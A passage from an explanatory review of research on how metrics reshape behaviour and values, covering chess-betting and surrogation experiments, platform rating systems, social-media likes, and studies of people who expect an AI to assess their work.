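In all three phases, players wrote a few sentences explaining each bet. The groups differed only in whether the boss would read the explanations in the second phase. Players whose explanations the boss would read bet much as before. The others shifted their bets towards games with a material advantage, since a bet on a side with no extra pieces would look foolish to someone who saw only the piece count.

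Once the boss had gone, the first group had no reason to favour material, because their own winnings depended on who won the game. Even so, their bias did not return to its original level. The group with readable explanations had little bias when the boss left. This design includes the baseline that the withdrawal test needs. The second group also helps rule out some mundane causes. If players had started counting pieces because they were tired, for example, both groups should have done so.

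The players seem to have changed their judgement of which positions were winning. They wanted to win their bets at the beginning and presumably still wanted to at the end, and nothing in the experiment requires us to think that they had come to value material for its own sake. Bentley's explanation involves cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own beliefs. A player who has repeatedly bet on material to impress a boss can reduce that discomfort by deciding that material really does matter more. In support of this, he found a larger effect among people with a strong preference for consistency.

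Habit is the main alternative to Bentley's account. Comparing the groups cannot rule it out, because only the group whose explanations went unread had spent ten boards practising biased bets. A preference for consistency would not obviously make someone more prone to habit, which slightly favours Bentley's account.

Either way, Bentley's players first changed what they did, for an ordinary reason, and their beliefs seem to have followed, whereas in Nguyen's cases a clear number attracts people before they change what they do. If this happens at work, gaming a measure can lead to sincere confusion about it. A person may begin by knowingly raising a number for her manager and later forget what was wrong with it.

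### Explaining, choosing and revising

Bentley's result suggests a fairly simple remedy, letting people explain a bad number to someone who will read the explanation. The explanations helped even though the boss could not verify them. Strategic Finance gives the example of an IT help desk that counted the tickets each technician closed per shift. Technicians picked easy tickets and left hard ones in the queue, sometimes for weeks. Management then had them send short daily reports, in which a technician could say that he had spent the day on one difficult problem, and the technicians no longer felt the need to pick easy tickets. The article offers this as an illustration and doesn't measure the improvement. Explanations also take time to write and read, and a boss with 200 subordinates may stop reading them. The law school deans explained their ranks to trustees and alumni year after year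 with little success, perhaps because those readers could always go back to the number.

A second remedy is to involve managers in choosing the strategy. Managers who help set strategy usually both discuss the options and make the choice, and Choi, Hecht and Tayler separated the two in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013). Choosing the strategy reduced surrogation, but deliberating about it without choosing did not, which surprised the researchers. They conclude that taking part in the choice is both necessary and sufficient to mitigate the problem. That is a strong conclusion to rest partly on a failure to find an effect, since longer or better deliberation might have worked.

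If the finding holds more widely, consulting employees about a metric will help less than letting them choose the goal behind it. The finding also fits Nguyen's complaint that people receive institutional values ready-made, as law school deans did with the aims built into the U.S. News formula. However, his remedy is to keep adapting a value over time, and the participants chose only once.

Measures that people can revise may help too. *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023) reports a 2 × 2 experiment on product innovation that varied whether the measurement system was flexible and whether the business environment was more or less dynamic. Flexibility significantly reduced surrogation when the environment was more dynamic and choosing one investment meant giving up something valuable, but not in all conditions.

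These conditions make sense because managers in a changing market can see that last year's measure no longer fits, and permission to revise it gives them a reason to recall what it was for. In a stable market, nothing prompts them to think about its purpose. The experiment is also relevant to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy of repeatedly replacing the proxy, because being able to revise a measure may itself help people remember what they value.

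Some organizations want their staff to surrogate. Jeff Reinking and two co-authors studied 27 executives and mid-level managers and found that executives deliberately designed dashboards (displays of key figures) so that staff would treat the measures as the strategy. Operational managers who thought their dashboard matched the company's strategy also thought it improved their performance, though both judgments are the managers' own perceptions. Still, a warehouse supervisor who just tries to keep late deliveries below 2% may serve customers well without thinking about corporate strategy, as long as someone above her keeps checking whether the figure still represents good service.

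### What brain imaging adds

Choi and colleagues theorize that people replace an abstract aim with a more accessible measure. *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* (Black, Kirwan and colleagues, 2022) looked for signs of this in the brain. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which rises and falls with the activity of nerve cells. The researchers recorded which brain regions became more active while participants processed phrases describing measures and phrases describing strategic objectives.

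Some brain regions are known to respond more strongly to concrete words such as "table" than to abstract words such as "justice", and others do the reverse. Using this contrast as a guide, Black and colleagues found that brain responses to measures and strategic objectives differed in much the same way as responses to concrete and abstract words. Greater brain activity and longer response times also went with less surrogation, which they take as support for the idea that more thought can reduce it.

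The first result supports one step of the theory, that people process a measure as more concrete than the aim it stands for. This was already plausible from the wording, since "customer survey score" names something more definite than "customer satisfaction" does. The scans don't show that people substitute the measure for the aim, because a person can find one idea more concrete than another and still keep the two distinct.

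The second result, that people who took longer surrogated less, is a correlation. They may have thought harder, or they may have understood the task better and seen more to think about. To show that effort protects people, an experiment would have to make some participants think longer and compare their choices with everyone else's. The correlation also suggests that people surrogate because the easy answer takes less work. If so, they could still consider the original goal if they stopped to think about it.

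Brain imaging also relies on a proxy, since activity in a region is an indirect sign of what someone is thinking, and the same region usually takes part in many kinds of thought. A scan therefore cannot show whether someone now cares about a survey score for its own sake. Their choices after the score has lost its use would be better evidence. *Assumptions beyond the science* (Niven and Boorman, 2016) urges caution about conclusions drawn from fMRI studies of behaviour in organizations. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Limits of Neuroscience in Business* discusses researchers who predicted cinema ticket sales from the brain activity of people watching trailers, and questions the claims that followed about improving marketing.

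### Points, numbers and step counts

Consumer psychologists have found related effects where no employer or strategy is involved. *Medium Maximization* (Hsee et al., 2003) studies the effect of a "medium", a token such as points or money that people receive for their effort and can trade for something they want. A medium has no value of its own, but it can change which option people choose.

In one experiment, summarized in AcaWiki's *Medium maximization*, students could work for six minutes and receive vanilla ice cream, or work for seven and receive pistachio. Most chose the shorter task. For other students, the shorter task earned 60 points, which they could exchange for vanilla, and the longer task earned 100 points, which they could exchange for pistachio. The points had no other use, but many more of these students chose the longer task.

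Hsee and his co-authors explain such choices by three illusions. In the ice cream experiment the medium creates an illusion of advantage, because 100 looks better than 60 even to someone who likes vanilla just as much. It can also create an illusion of certainty. A worker who is sure to receive 50 lottery tickets may feel that her reward is certain, although what the tickets will win is not. The third is an illusion of linearity. Suppose each hour of work earns 100 points, and 100, 200 and 300 points buy 10, 14 and 16 songs. The points rise steadily, so the third hour looks as worthwhile as the first, but it adds only 2 songs while the first adds 10. (The lottery tickets and the songs are invented examples.)

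The students treated points as the goal while they made the decision, because comparing two numbers was easier than imagining two desserts and weighing the difference against a minute's work. Nobody would expect them to hoard points they could no longer exchange for ice cream, so the points had not become a lasting goal.

Numbers can influence people's choices even when no one earns them. In *Does Counting Change What Counts?*, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) asked people to make trade-offs, such as choosing between an employee more likely to advance in the company and one more likely to stay. They randomly chose which quality to present as a number and presented the other in words or as a graphic. People tended to favour the option that was better on the numerical quality. The researchers call this quantification fixation and attribute it partly to numbers being easier to compare.

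The quality shown as a number was chosen at random, so the participants' prior values can't explain the shift. The same person might prefer the employee likely to advance when advancement is shown as a number, and the one likely to stay when retention is. She still wants to choose a good employee, but the format changes how much attention she gives each part of that goal. This effect is more modest than value capture, but it could occur whenever someone compares colleges, hospitals or job applicants on a page with a few numbers and many paragraphs.

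Etkin's experiments come closer to showing a change in what people want. *Why Counting Your Steps Could Make You Unhappier*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, describes six experiments in which people coloured, read or walked, some of them with a measure of how much they had done. Measurement led people to do more of an activity but could also make them enjoy it less, and they did less of it once the tracking stopped. In a passage from a 2016 article, reproduced by Augustin in *Research Design Connection*, Etkin writes that measurement draws attention to output and so makes an enjoyable activity feel more like work. The effect is similar to the way payment can undermine interest in a task, but it can occur "even in the absence of explicit external incentives".

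Enjoyment is one of the reasons people read or walk, so losing it affects their motives and not just their attention. Etkin's participants did less after the tracking stopped, which suggests that they had lost some of an old motive without acquiring a lasting new one. This differs from the change Nguyen describes, in which a captured walker would keep chasing steps after her counter broke, or at least miss having a target. A researcher whose withdrawal test looked only for persistence would miss the lost motive, because she would see that the behaviour had fallen and conclude that the measure had no lasting effect.

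Other research, however, links self-tracking to more exercise, healthier habits and less bedtime procrastination. *Living by the numbers* (Pettinico and Milne, 2017) found that people expected numerical tracking to increase their motivation in several areas of life, although older people were less convinced. The study asked only about anticipated motivation at the start of a change, so its result is compatible with Etkin's. Someone may correctly expect a step counter to get her walking but not foresee that she will enjoy the walks less.

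People also choose what to count. *Consumer Demand for Personal Quantification* (Pan, Reiff and Etkin, 2024) combined surveys, data collected from websites and experiments, with 8,101 participants or observations in all, and found that people prefer to quantify behaviour that they already consider important and controllable, and that is not too private. This makes it harder to infer value capture from everyday observation. If people who track their running care more about running than people who don't, they may have cared more before they started tracking. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning the measure, but that also removes the choice, and the work on strategy selection suggests that choosing for oneself may help protect people.

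### Short tasks and borrowed goals

Nearly all these studies are brief, and the stakes are small. Bentley's final phase had only ten boards, too few to show whether the players' bias would have faded by the fiftieth. Strategic Finance nevertheless concludes that such a bias is very hard to remove once incentives are in place, and may become part of a company's culture as the people who hold it are promoted. This could be true, and Sauder saw hints of something like it among associate deans, but an experiment without companies or promotions can't establish it. A player who bet badly for a whole season would lose money and might work out why, while a university that mistakes its rank for its quality may never get such clear feedback.

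The experimenters also supplied most of the goals. Akinyele's participants had known about the city's water for only a few minutes when they decided how much of its quality to give up, so those who neglected that goal may never have adopted it. Doctors or teachers who have cared about their work for 20 years might be much harder to confuse, but they also have 20 years in which to become confused, so laboratory experiments could just as easily understate the effect as exaggerate it. Bentley's players are a partial exception, because they brought real knowledge of chess to the task. A temporary boss could still disturb their judgement of a position, which is stronger evidence than a stranger's choice about an imaginary water plant.

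Applying the word surrogation to real organizations, outside the laboratory, is also risky. In a 2019 article for Harvard Business Review, Michael Harris and Tayler used it to explain the scandal at the American bank Wells Fargo, where employees opened accounts that customers had not asked for. They argued that a metric for cross-selling, the sale of extra products to existing customers, had displaced the bank's strategy of building long-term relationships. But an employee who secretly opens an account in a customer's name is unlikely to believe that he is building a relationship with her. He is gaming the metric, probably to keep his job. Executives who took the rising number of accounts per customer as proof that relationships were deepening are better candidates for surrogation. Such managers can keep a bad metric in place without any change in what they want, because they believe from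 the figures that they are already getting it.

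## Studies of workers, journalists and users under algorithmic scores

Bentley's chess players tried to impress a temporary boss for ten boards, with little at stake. Many people now spend years under scores that software continually updates, and some need a good score to pay the rent. Researchers have interviewed these people, done the same work themselves and analysed millions of posts and ratings. But as in the statistical studies, the score and its rewards are usually still in place during the research, so it is hard to tell what people want.

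### How software manages work

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, rate, reward or dismiss workers. On a ride-hailing platform such as Uber or Lyft, it works as a loop:

1. The app collects data on a driver, including her location, how smoothly she brakes, which rides she declines and how many stars her passengers give her.
2. Software turns the data into scores, such as an average rating and an acceptance rate.
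3. The platform uses the scores to hand out rewards and penalties. A high rating may bring priority at airports, while a driver with persistently low ratings loses access to the app.
4. The driver sees the result and changes how she works, which gives the app new data.

News sites and social media have similar feedback loops, but people compete for attention instead of rides. Clicks and likes help determine what readers see next, and writers can watch those counts rise or stall.

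Such a loop is much faster than an annual ranking, since a driver can check her rating after every trip. U.S. News graded whole law schools, but a platform scores each driver and can send her a personal message saying, for instance, that ten more minutes of driving would match yesterday's earnings. Platforms also often keep the formula secret, whereas deans knew how much weight U.S. News gave to LSAT scores and could plan around it. Secrecy makes the formula harder for workers to game, but it also prevents them from seeing what the formula leaves out.

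Algorithmic management has spread well beyond platforms. *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), by the EU agency Eurofound, reports that a computer program monitors the performance of 19% of employees surveyed in 2024, allocates tasks to 18% and sets the working hours of 10%. *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that software automatically allocates the schedules of 24% of EU workers. The surveys asked different questions, so the share of workers with automated schedules evidently depends a good deal on the wording.

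The Joint Research Centre separates algorithmic direction, which gives workers shifts and instructions, from algorithmic evaluation, which compares and rewards them. The distinction matters here because a shift rota does not give workers a score to pursue. Eurofound found more job strain among employees whose performance is monitored by software, though employers may also be more likely to install such software where work is already intense.

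### Why almost everyone has five stars

Platforms get much of their data from customer ratings, which tend to become less informative over time. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) studied a large online marketplace where clients hire freelancers for remote work such as programming and data entry. Clients rate the freelancer out of five stars after each job. Between 2007 and 2016, the average rating rose from 3.74 to 4.85, and the share of jobs with a perfect rating from 33% to 85%.

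More than half of the rise in ratings was inflation, meaning that clients gave higher ratings without being more satisfied. Filippas and colleagues estimated this by training a model to predict star ratings from the written comments of early clients, then applying it to later comments. The later comments were warmer, so some of the rise may reflect better work, but ratings rose much more than the comments predicted. Clients who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

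The platform also began asking clients for a private rating that freelancers would not see. Of the clients who said privately that they would definitely not hire the freelancer again, 28.4% publicly gave at least four stars. After ten months, the platform started showing future clients each freelancer's average private rating, calculated in batches so that nobody could tell who had given which score. Private ratings began to rise immediately, while the tone of written comments changed little. Clients were more likely to be avoiding harm to someone's chances of finding work than protecting themselves from an angry freelancer, since their scores could not be traced to them.

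Rating inflation then reinforces itself. Once the average has risen from 3.7 to 4.85, four stars are no longer a compliment and may keep a freelancer from getting her next job, so a client with a minor complaint gives five.

The clients' private answers suggest that they still knew good work from bad and preferred the good. They stopped reporting the difference once doing so could hurt somebody. In most of the cases so far, a metric went wrong because people wanted to look better, but this one went wrong partly because clients were being kind to the people they rated.

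### Freelancers judged by a secret formula

When nearly all of a platform's workers have five stars, the platform has a reason to look for a score that is harder to inflate. In *The Invisible Cage*, Rahman (2021) studied freelancers on a platform that introduced such a score without disclosing the formula. He used interviews, archival records and his own observations as a registered user.

Under the new system, some freelancers' scores rose at the end of a project, while others' fell even though they had noticed nothing wrong. They had no way to appeal. The Marxist Sociology Blog's *Opaque algorithms are creating an invisible cage for platform workers* (2021), Rahman's summary of the study, quotes a highly rated freelancer who compared the system to getting a grade in a class without knowing the criteria. Some freelancers thought they had worked out the formula, but then it seemed to change,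 or other freelancers reported something different.

Rahman found that some freelancers experimented with ways to raise their score, while others restricted what they did on the platform. Those who experimented might, for example, try shorter contracts to see whether their score changed, and those who restricted their activity might turn down unfamiliar clients.

Freelancers' reactions depended on how much they relied on the platform for income and whether their score had fallen. Those who relied on it and whose score had fallen tried to persuade clients to deal with them outside the platform, which could get their accounts suspended. Those who did not rely on it looked for work elsewhere, though no other platform offered the same access to clients. Both reactions hurt the platform, which earns nothing from jobs arranged outside it.

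This looks much more like compliance by people who need the income than a change in what they want. Someone who valued the score for its own sake would not try to take her clients somewhere it didn't count. Even complying was hard, because nobody knew what the formula required.

The study is also somewhat relevant to the claim that a metric does more harm when people are removed from the process. The freelancers had nobody to explain a bad score to, unlike the chess players whose boss read their explanations. But Rahman did not compare them with freelancers under a human supervisor, who might have been just as arbitrary.

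### Drivers who turn the rating into a game

Some ride-hail drivers pursue high ratings with enthusiasm. Cameron (2022), in *“Making Out” While Driving*, interviewed 63 drivers in 23 North American cities, most of them more than once, and worked as a driver herself. “Making out” was a factory game, described by the sociologist Michael Burawoy in the 1970s, in which machine operators tried to beat their production quotas and worked hard as a result.

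Cameron found drivers playing two games. In the relational game, they tried to give passengers a good ride and used the rating to keep score. One kept three chargers, water, an umbrella and two blankets in the car. In the efficiency game, drivers tried to earn the most money in the least time. They avoided conversation and refused to stop for fast food. One of them called the ratings "a joke", and another said of the app's badges, "Give me cash". They recorded their earnings in their own spreadsheets because they did not trust the app.

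Every driver could quote their rating to two decimal places. The platform required only a rating somewhere in the mid-4s, yet one driver spent two months trying to get from 4.8 to 4.9, just for fun. Cameron writes that this improvement brings no concrete benefit, and drivers in the relational game did not report larger tips. Still, this is not a clear example of people pursuing a number for its own sake. The platform did not publish its exact minimum, so a high rating gave drivers some protection against a run of unreasonable passengers. Cameron also mentions priority at airports as a reward for drivers who did well.

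For many of these drivers, the rating seems to have confirmed that they were good with people, which they already cared about. They reread passengers' compliments as well as checking their ratings. The best candidate for value capture is a driver who called his rating "addicting" and, after almost a year away from driving, came back just as determined to keep it near perfect. But he was returning to the same app and the same rating, so nobody knows whether he would have carried the sausages without it.

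Another driver, who had described himself as the platform's partner and put a lot into the relational game, quickly lost his attachment after the platform temporarily banned him over a dubious complaint. When Cameron interviewed him again, he mentioned neither game, and he quit soon after he was reinstated. The rating's meaning for him had depended on his belief that the platform treated him fairly.

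The games did not reflect fixed personality types either. Cameron quotes one woman who reread her reviews for motivation but also said she wanted to deliver passengers quickly, collect her money and get them out of her car.

Some of the enthusiasm may come from who stays in the job. Estimates of annual turnover among ride-hail drivers run from 40% to 70%, and most drivers last less than six months. Cameron's drivers had worked for an average of 14 months at their first interview and had an average rating of 4.87. Drivers who hated the ratings or did badly on them had probably quit at higher rates, so the app may not have changed anyone's values.

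### Clicks in New York and Paris

Journalists can judge their work by professional standards as well as by scores, but their employers need traffic. American news sites earn more from advertisers when more people view their pages (Stanford News, 2018). *Counting Clicks* (2018), by the sociologist Angèle Christin, examines how journalists handle this conflict by comparing a news website in New York with one in Paris.

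The two newsrooms received similar traffic data but responded to it differently. In New York, editors made important decisions based on traffic, but staff writers were relatively unconcerned about it. In Paris, editors were conflicted about the figures, while staff writers fixated on them. In *Metrics at Work* (2020), a book based on four years of fieldwork and more than 100 interviews, Christin reports that the media groups she studied had similar editorial goals, software and even office furniture. She attributes the contrast to the different histories of journalism in the United States and France.

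The New York writers are evidence that professional culture can weaken a metric's influence. Most of them did not worry much about traffic, even though their site followed it closely. A plausible reason is that writers can ignore the numbers if their editors deal with them. Writers whose editors can't decide what clicks are worth may have to decide for themselves.

But the culture did more to keep writers from thinking about clicks than to keep clicks from shaping what the site published. A New York writer who was indifferent to clicks could still produce stories that attracted them, because her editor had chosen the stories for that reason. In Paris, the leadership had doubts about pursuing clicks, but the staff were preoccupied with them. An institution can therefore pursue a goal its members don't care about, or the reverse. The ranked law schools resembled the New York site in this respect.

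The reason the Parisian writers fixated on traffic is less clear. Christin (2014) noted that many publications were introducing bonuses based on traffic, which would give writers a financial reason to watch the count. But money may not be the whole explanation. In the LSE's *Web analytics in the workplace*, Christin writes that web metrics had at least three sets of meanings in newsrooms, depending on the context and who used them. Some writers may have come to see a large audience as proof that their work matters, which would be application capture in Nguyen's sense.

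*Counting Clicks* compares only one website in each country, so differences in ownership or in a few editors' personalities could explain part of the contrast. Even so, the contrast is hard to reconcile with the idea that a metric has the same effect on everyone who sees it.

### Fitting a learning model to likes

Most people earn no money from likes, so studies of social media can largely set aside income as a motive. In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) tested whether likes affect people's posting much as food affects a rat that can press a lever for it. A rat that receives more food presses faster, because it misses more food in every idle minute. By the same logic, people who have been getting many likes should post again sooner.

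The data covered more than a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and on three forums, about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. Lindström and colleagues fitted a learning model to each person's posts. In outline, the procedure works like this:

1. List the time between each post and the next, and the likes that each post received.
2. Write a rule that predicts the next gap. The rule keeps a running estimate of how rewarding posting has been and predicts a shorter gap when the estimate is high. It has three adjustable numbers, which represent how fast the person learns from new likes, how often she posted at the start and how much the effort of posting puts her off.
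3. Search for the values of these three numbers that make the person's actual gaps most probable.
4. Do the same for a simpler rule that ignores likes and assumes a stable typical gap, which needs only one adjustable number.
5. Compare the two rules, with a penalty for the extra numbers, because a more flexible rule will fit better partly by luck.

As a simplified example of the second step, suppose a user's running estimate is 20 likes and her next post gets 40. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way towards the new result, to 22, and the rule predicts that she will post again slightly sooner. With a learning rate of zero, likes would not affect when she posts.

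For the last step, Lindström and colleagues used the Akaike information criterion, 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of adjustable numbers in a rule and L is the probability of the data under their best-fitting values. A lower result is better. Suppose, with invented figures, that the learning rule has three adjustable numbers and a ln L of −400, while the simple rule has one and a ln L of −405. The results are 806 and 812, which favours the learning rule. If the learning rule's ln L were −403, both results would be 812, because the penalty for its two extra numbers would cancel out its better fit.

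The learning rule did better for about 70% of Instagram users. The table shows how much shorter the gap between posts was when the model's estimate of recent reward was high instead of low.

| Platform | People | Reduction in the gap between posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instagram | 2,039 | 18% (about 8 hours) |
| Men's fashion forum | 541 | 8% |
| Women's fashion forum | 773 | 16% |
| Gardening forum | 813 | 18% |

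These figures do not prove that likes caused the faster posting, because someone on an exciting holiday may take better photographs, get more likes and also post more often. Lindström and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted for 25 minutes. Halfway through, the number of likes per post switched from a range of 0–9 to 10–19, or the reverse. People waited 10.9% longer between posts when they were getting fewer likes. This supports a causal effect, at least over 25 minutes with strangers.

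Users also differed a lot in how they responded to likes. One group in the platform data barely responded, and Instagram users with many followers seemed to gain less from each like.

*Youths' sensitivity to social media feedback* (2024) later applied a similar model to a larger sample of more than 1.6 million posts by 16,613 Instagram users. It compared people aged 13 to 19 with people in their thirties and found that the younger group responded more strongly to likes, according to the National Elf Service's *Adolescents are more sensitive to social media feedback*. The posts date from 2014 and 2015, and Instagram has changed considerably since then.

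These models assume that people already find likes rewarding and describe how they learn when to post. Like Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, they do not explain how people came to want the reward. Participants in the experiment posted more slowly when likes became scarcer, which is what we would expect if their behaviour followed the reward and their goals stayed the same. The results are good evidence of learned behaviour, but they do not show whether someone who has posted for likes for ten years still remembers their original reasons for posting.

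### Likes, shares and moral outrage

In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) investigated whether feedback changes what people express, as well as when they post. They trained a classifier on 26,000 labelled tweets to recognise moral outrage, which they defined as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived moral violation, together with blame or a wish to punish. They applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. About half of these users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court, and the rest about a passenger forcibly removed from a United Airlines flight.

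Twitter users whose outraged tweets received twice as much feedback as usual expressed about 2% to 3% more outrage the next day they tweeted. The estimate adjusts for how much they tweeted, how many followers they had and how much outrage they had expressed in the past week. It also adjusts for likes and shares on their other tweets, since people tend to tweet more of everything when they get more feedback. In two experiments with 240 people on a simulated version of Twitter, positive feedback also made outrage more likely.

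Although an effect of 2% to 3% is small, Brady and colleagues argue that it can add up over time, and that politicians with large followings may get many times more feedback. But feedback had less effect on people who had been tweeting for longer. Brady and colleagues suggest that these people may have done most of their learning early on. If so, the total effect would be larger than the measured one, but it would not keep growing indefinitely.

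Users surrounded by ideologically extreme accounts expressed more outrage than their own politics would predict, and paid less attention to likes and shares when deciding whether to express it. According to the British Psychological Society's *“Liking” outraged posts encourages people to express more outrage in the future*, such feedback had a particularly strong effect on people in politically moderate networks. People in extreme networks could see what was normal from everyone else's posts, so hiding like counts there might not change much.

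None of this shows that users became angrier, because a tweet is only a rough guide to what its writer feels. *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (Brady, Luo and colleagues, 2023) found that readers thought people who wrote tweets were more outraged than those people reported being. The gap was larger among readers who spent more time learning about politics on social media. Overestimating individuals' outrage also led readers to overestimate the outrage of whole groups and to believe that hostile communication was more normal than it was. If people then adjust their own posts to what they think is normal, a group could become harsher in public without any of its members feeling more outraged.

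## Experiments and company cases with AI as the judge or AI use as the target

Job applicants seldom know how an AI system will score them, so they guess what it rewards and present themselves accordingly. They can guess wrong, much as Twitter users who overestimate one another's outrage may adapt to a norm that hardly exists. In several recent experiments, researchers told some people that an AI would judge them and others that a human would. This comparison can show what changes when an AI replaces a human judge, which the studies of schools and hospitals could not.

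### Applicants who expect an AI assessor

*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants. People who expected an AI to assess them described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than people who expected a human to, although nobody had told them how the AI worked.

In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college and rated statements such as "I would figure things out logically" on a seven-point scale. Average agreement with the analytical statements was 6.00 among those expecting an AI to assess them and 5.59 among those expecting a human. For the intuitive statements, the averages were 4.20 and 4.82 respectively. Both gaps are a little over 0.4 standard deviations. If the answers are roughly normally distributed, a random person from the AI group would give a more analytical answer than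 a random person from the other group about 62% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. In a sample of 1,166 people chosen to represent the US population, the gap was 0.30 standard deviations.

Another study added a group who simply described themselves, with no mention of any assessment.

| Who would assess the participant | Average analytical score (out of 7) |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody | 5.42 |
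| A human | 5.60 |
| An AI | 5.85 |

People adjusted their answers for a human assessor too, but more than twice as much for an AI. At least four days later, they answered again for a randomly chosen assessor. People who switched from a human to an AI described themselves as more analytical, and the reverse switch had the opposite effect. This is close to a withdrawal test, except that the study replaced the assessor instead of removing it. Answers that shift back within days suggest that people had changed what they showed the assessor, not how they saw themselves.

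Even a temporary adjustment can affect who gets a job. If an employer accepted only people who scored above 6, 27% of the participants would pass under AI assessment but fail under human assessment. Some of that is noise, since people who usually score about 6 may score above it one day and below it another. The change might also be smaller for an employer with a fixed number of places, because applicants' ranking stays the same if they all adjust equally. But in the representative sample, younger participants adjusted more.

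### What applicants think the AI wants

Goergen and colleagues also ran experiments with a real reward, because people describing themselves to an imaginary college had nothing at stake. Participants ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well they described them, and a good ranking could get them into an exclusive research pool. The table gives the median sum of the ranks of the four analytical attributes. The sum can range from 10, if all four are ranked first, to 26, if all four are ranked last, so a lower number means a more analytical self-description.

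| Participants | Human assessor | AI assessor | AI assessor, with a further instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,789 | 18 | 16 | (none) |
| 2,321 | 20 | 18 | 20, after people wrote down how their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong |
| 2,370 | 20 | 19 | 21, after people wrote down why an algorithm might focus on emotions and intuition |
| 2,370 | 20 | 18 | 19, when people heard that a human would make the final decision |

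These effects are small but consistent. The two writing exercises are good evidence that beliefs about AI cause them. One exercise removed the effect and the other reversed it, although participants learned nothing about how the algorithm scored people in either. In the representative sample, the effect did not differ significantly with people's AI literacy or familiarity with AI.

People can therefore adapt to a scoring rule that they have only imagined. Suppose a hospital buys software that scores applicants for nursing jobs on warmth. Applicants who assume that the software rewards logic will play down their warmth, and the hospital may turn away some of its warmest candidates. Nobody would have intended this result or predicted it from an accurate description of the software. Laws such as the European Union's AI Act require organizations to disclose AI assessment, which makes it more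 important that they also explain what the AI assesses. A full explanation, however, would make the assessment easier to game.

When participants heard that an AI would assess them first but a human would make the final decision, their answers fell about halfway between those of the other two groups. This matters for the gradual-disempowerment argument because many organizations offer a human final decision as a safeguard, and here it only partly restored the way people present themselves to a human.

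Most participants were paid volunteers on research websites, and the evidence from real applicants is weaker. On Upwork, a freelancing platform, 278 people applied for one of two identical jobs. Those who expected an AI to assess them rated themselves 4.41 out of 7 for being analytical, against 4.02 for those who expected a human, but the researchers could not guarantee random assignment. Among 1,421 people who took a recruitment company's tests, those who suspected an algorithm was assessing them reported adjusting their behaviour slightly more (a correlation of 0.12).

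Emanuel de Bellis, one of the researchers, goes much further than the experiments when he says in the University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025) that "we become what we believe AI wants to see". People changed their answers when the assessor changed, so they had not changed as people, at least not within a few days. Being assessed this way throughout a career might have a deeper effect, but nobody has measured that.

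### Captions written for ChatGPT

Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, studied a real work task instead of self-descriptions. In November 2024 they recruited 208 people on Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to write captions of 150 to 400 characters for 20 pictures of daily life, such as a vendor squeezing oranges. They randomly assigned 105 people to a ChatGPT evaluator and 103 to a human one, and told each person only about their own evaluator. Both evaluators judged how interesting and accurate a caption was and how much effort it showed. A caption in the top 30% for its picture earned $1, so the number of bonuses did not depend on how lenient the evaluator was.

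Afterwards ChatGPT and three graduate students each graded all the captions.

| | Writers expecting a human | Writers expecting ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average length | 229 characters | 251 characters |
| Average time per caption | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| ChatGPT's average grade (out of 9) | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Students' average grade (out of 9) | 4.97 | 5.07 |

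People who expected ChatGPT to grade their captions wrote more in less time. They also pasted in text about twice as often, which Almog and colleagues treat as a sign of outside help. The difference in length explains much of the apparent disagreement between the student graders and ChatGPT about which captions were better. An extra 100 characters raised a caption's grade by about 1 point with the students and half a point with ChatGPT. The captions written for ChatGPT were 22 characters longer, so the students should have graded them about 0.22 points higher. They graded them only 0.10 points higher, so these captions were about 0.12 points worse than others of the same length. The same calculation for ChatGPT's grades gives a deficit of about 0.38 points. In the full analysis, captions written for ChatGPT were worse at a given length by 12% to 21% of a standard deviation, depending on who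 graded them and how.

It is debatable whether this counts as worse work. People wrote more because they expected ChatGPT to evaluate them, and someone who writes 250 characters for a human may be unusually diligent, so comparing captions of equal length may mean comparing different kinds of people. Judged by the students' grades, announcing an AI evaluator slightly improved the captions, because the students liked captions with pasted text. The lower grades ChatGPT gave are firmer evidence of a loss in quality, since they were lower even without correcting for length.

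The writers also seem to have misjudged their readers. Almog and colleagues suspect that people kept captions short because they thought a human would prefer short ones, but the students rewarded length twice as much as ChatGPT did.

People may take more care for a human evaluator because a high score from a human makes them happier. When participants in the experiment were asked how happy a high score made them, leaving the money aside, those with a human evaluator averaged 4.41 out of 5 and those with ChatGPT 4.09. If so, a company that switched to software would lose some motivation that bonuses don't provide. But it would have a strong financial reason to switch. ChatGPT graded all the captions for $11.67, while the students cost $6,480 and took an average of 54 hours each.

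### An AI code reviewer on GitHub

*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) examines two years of contributions to open-source software on GitHub. Anyone can propose a change to such a project by submitting a pull request, which a human maintainer accepts or rejects. In February 2025 GitHub introduced Copilot Reviewer, an AI tool that comments on pull requests but leaves the decision to the maintainer. The study compares 689 maintainers who used it with 1,902 who did not.

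Human contributors at first submitted many more pull requests to maintainers who had adopted the AI reviewer, but the increase faded quickly and submissions eventually fell below the comparison group's level. Pull requests from bots kept rising. Human contributions also became smaller, with about 14% fewer added lines of code and 34% fewer changed files. Over the whole period, maintainers with the AI reviewer handled about 10% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, so the tool did not reduce their workload.

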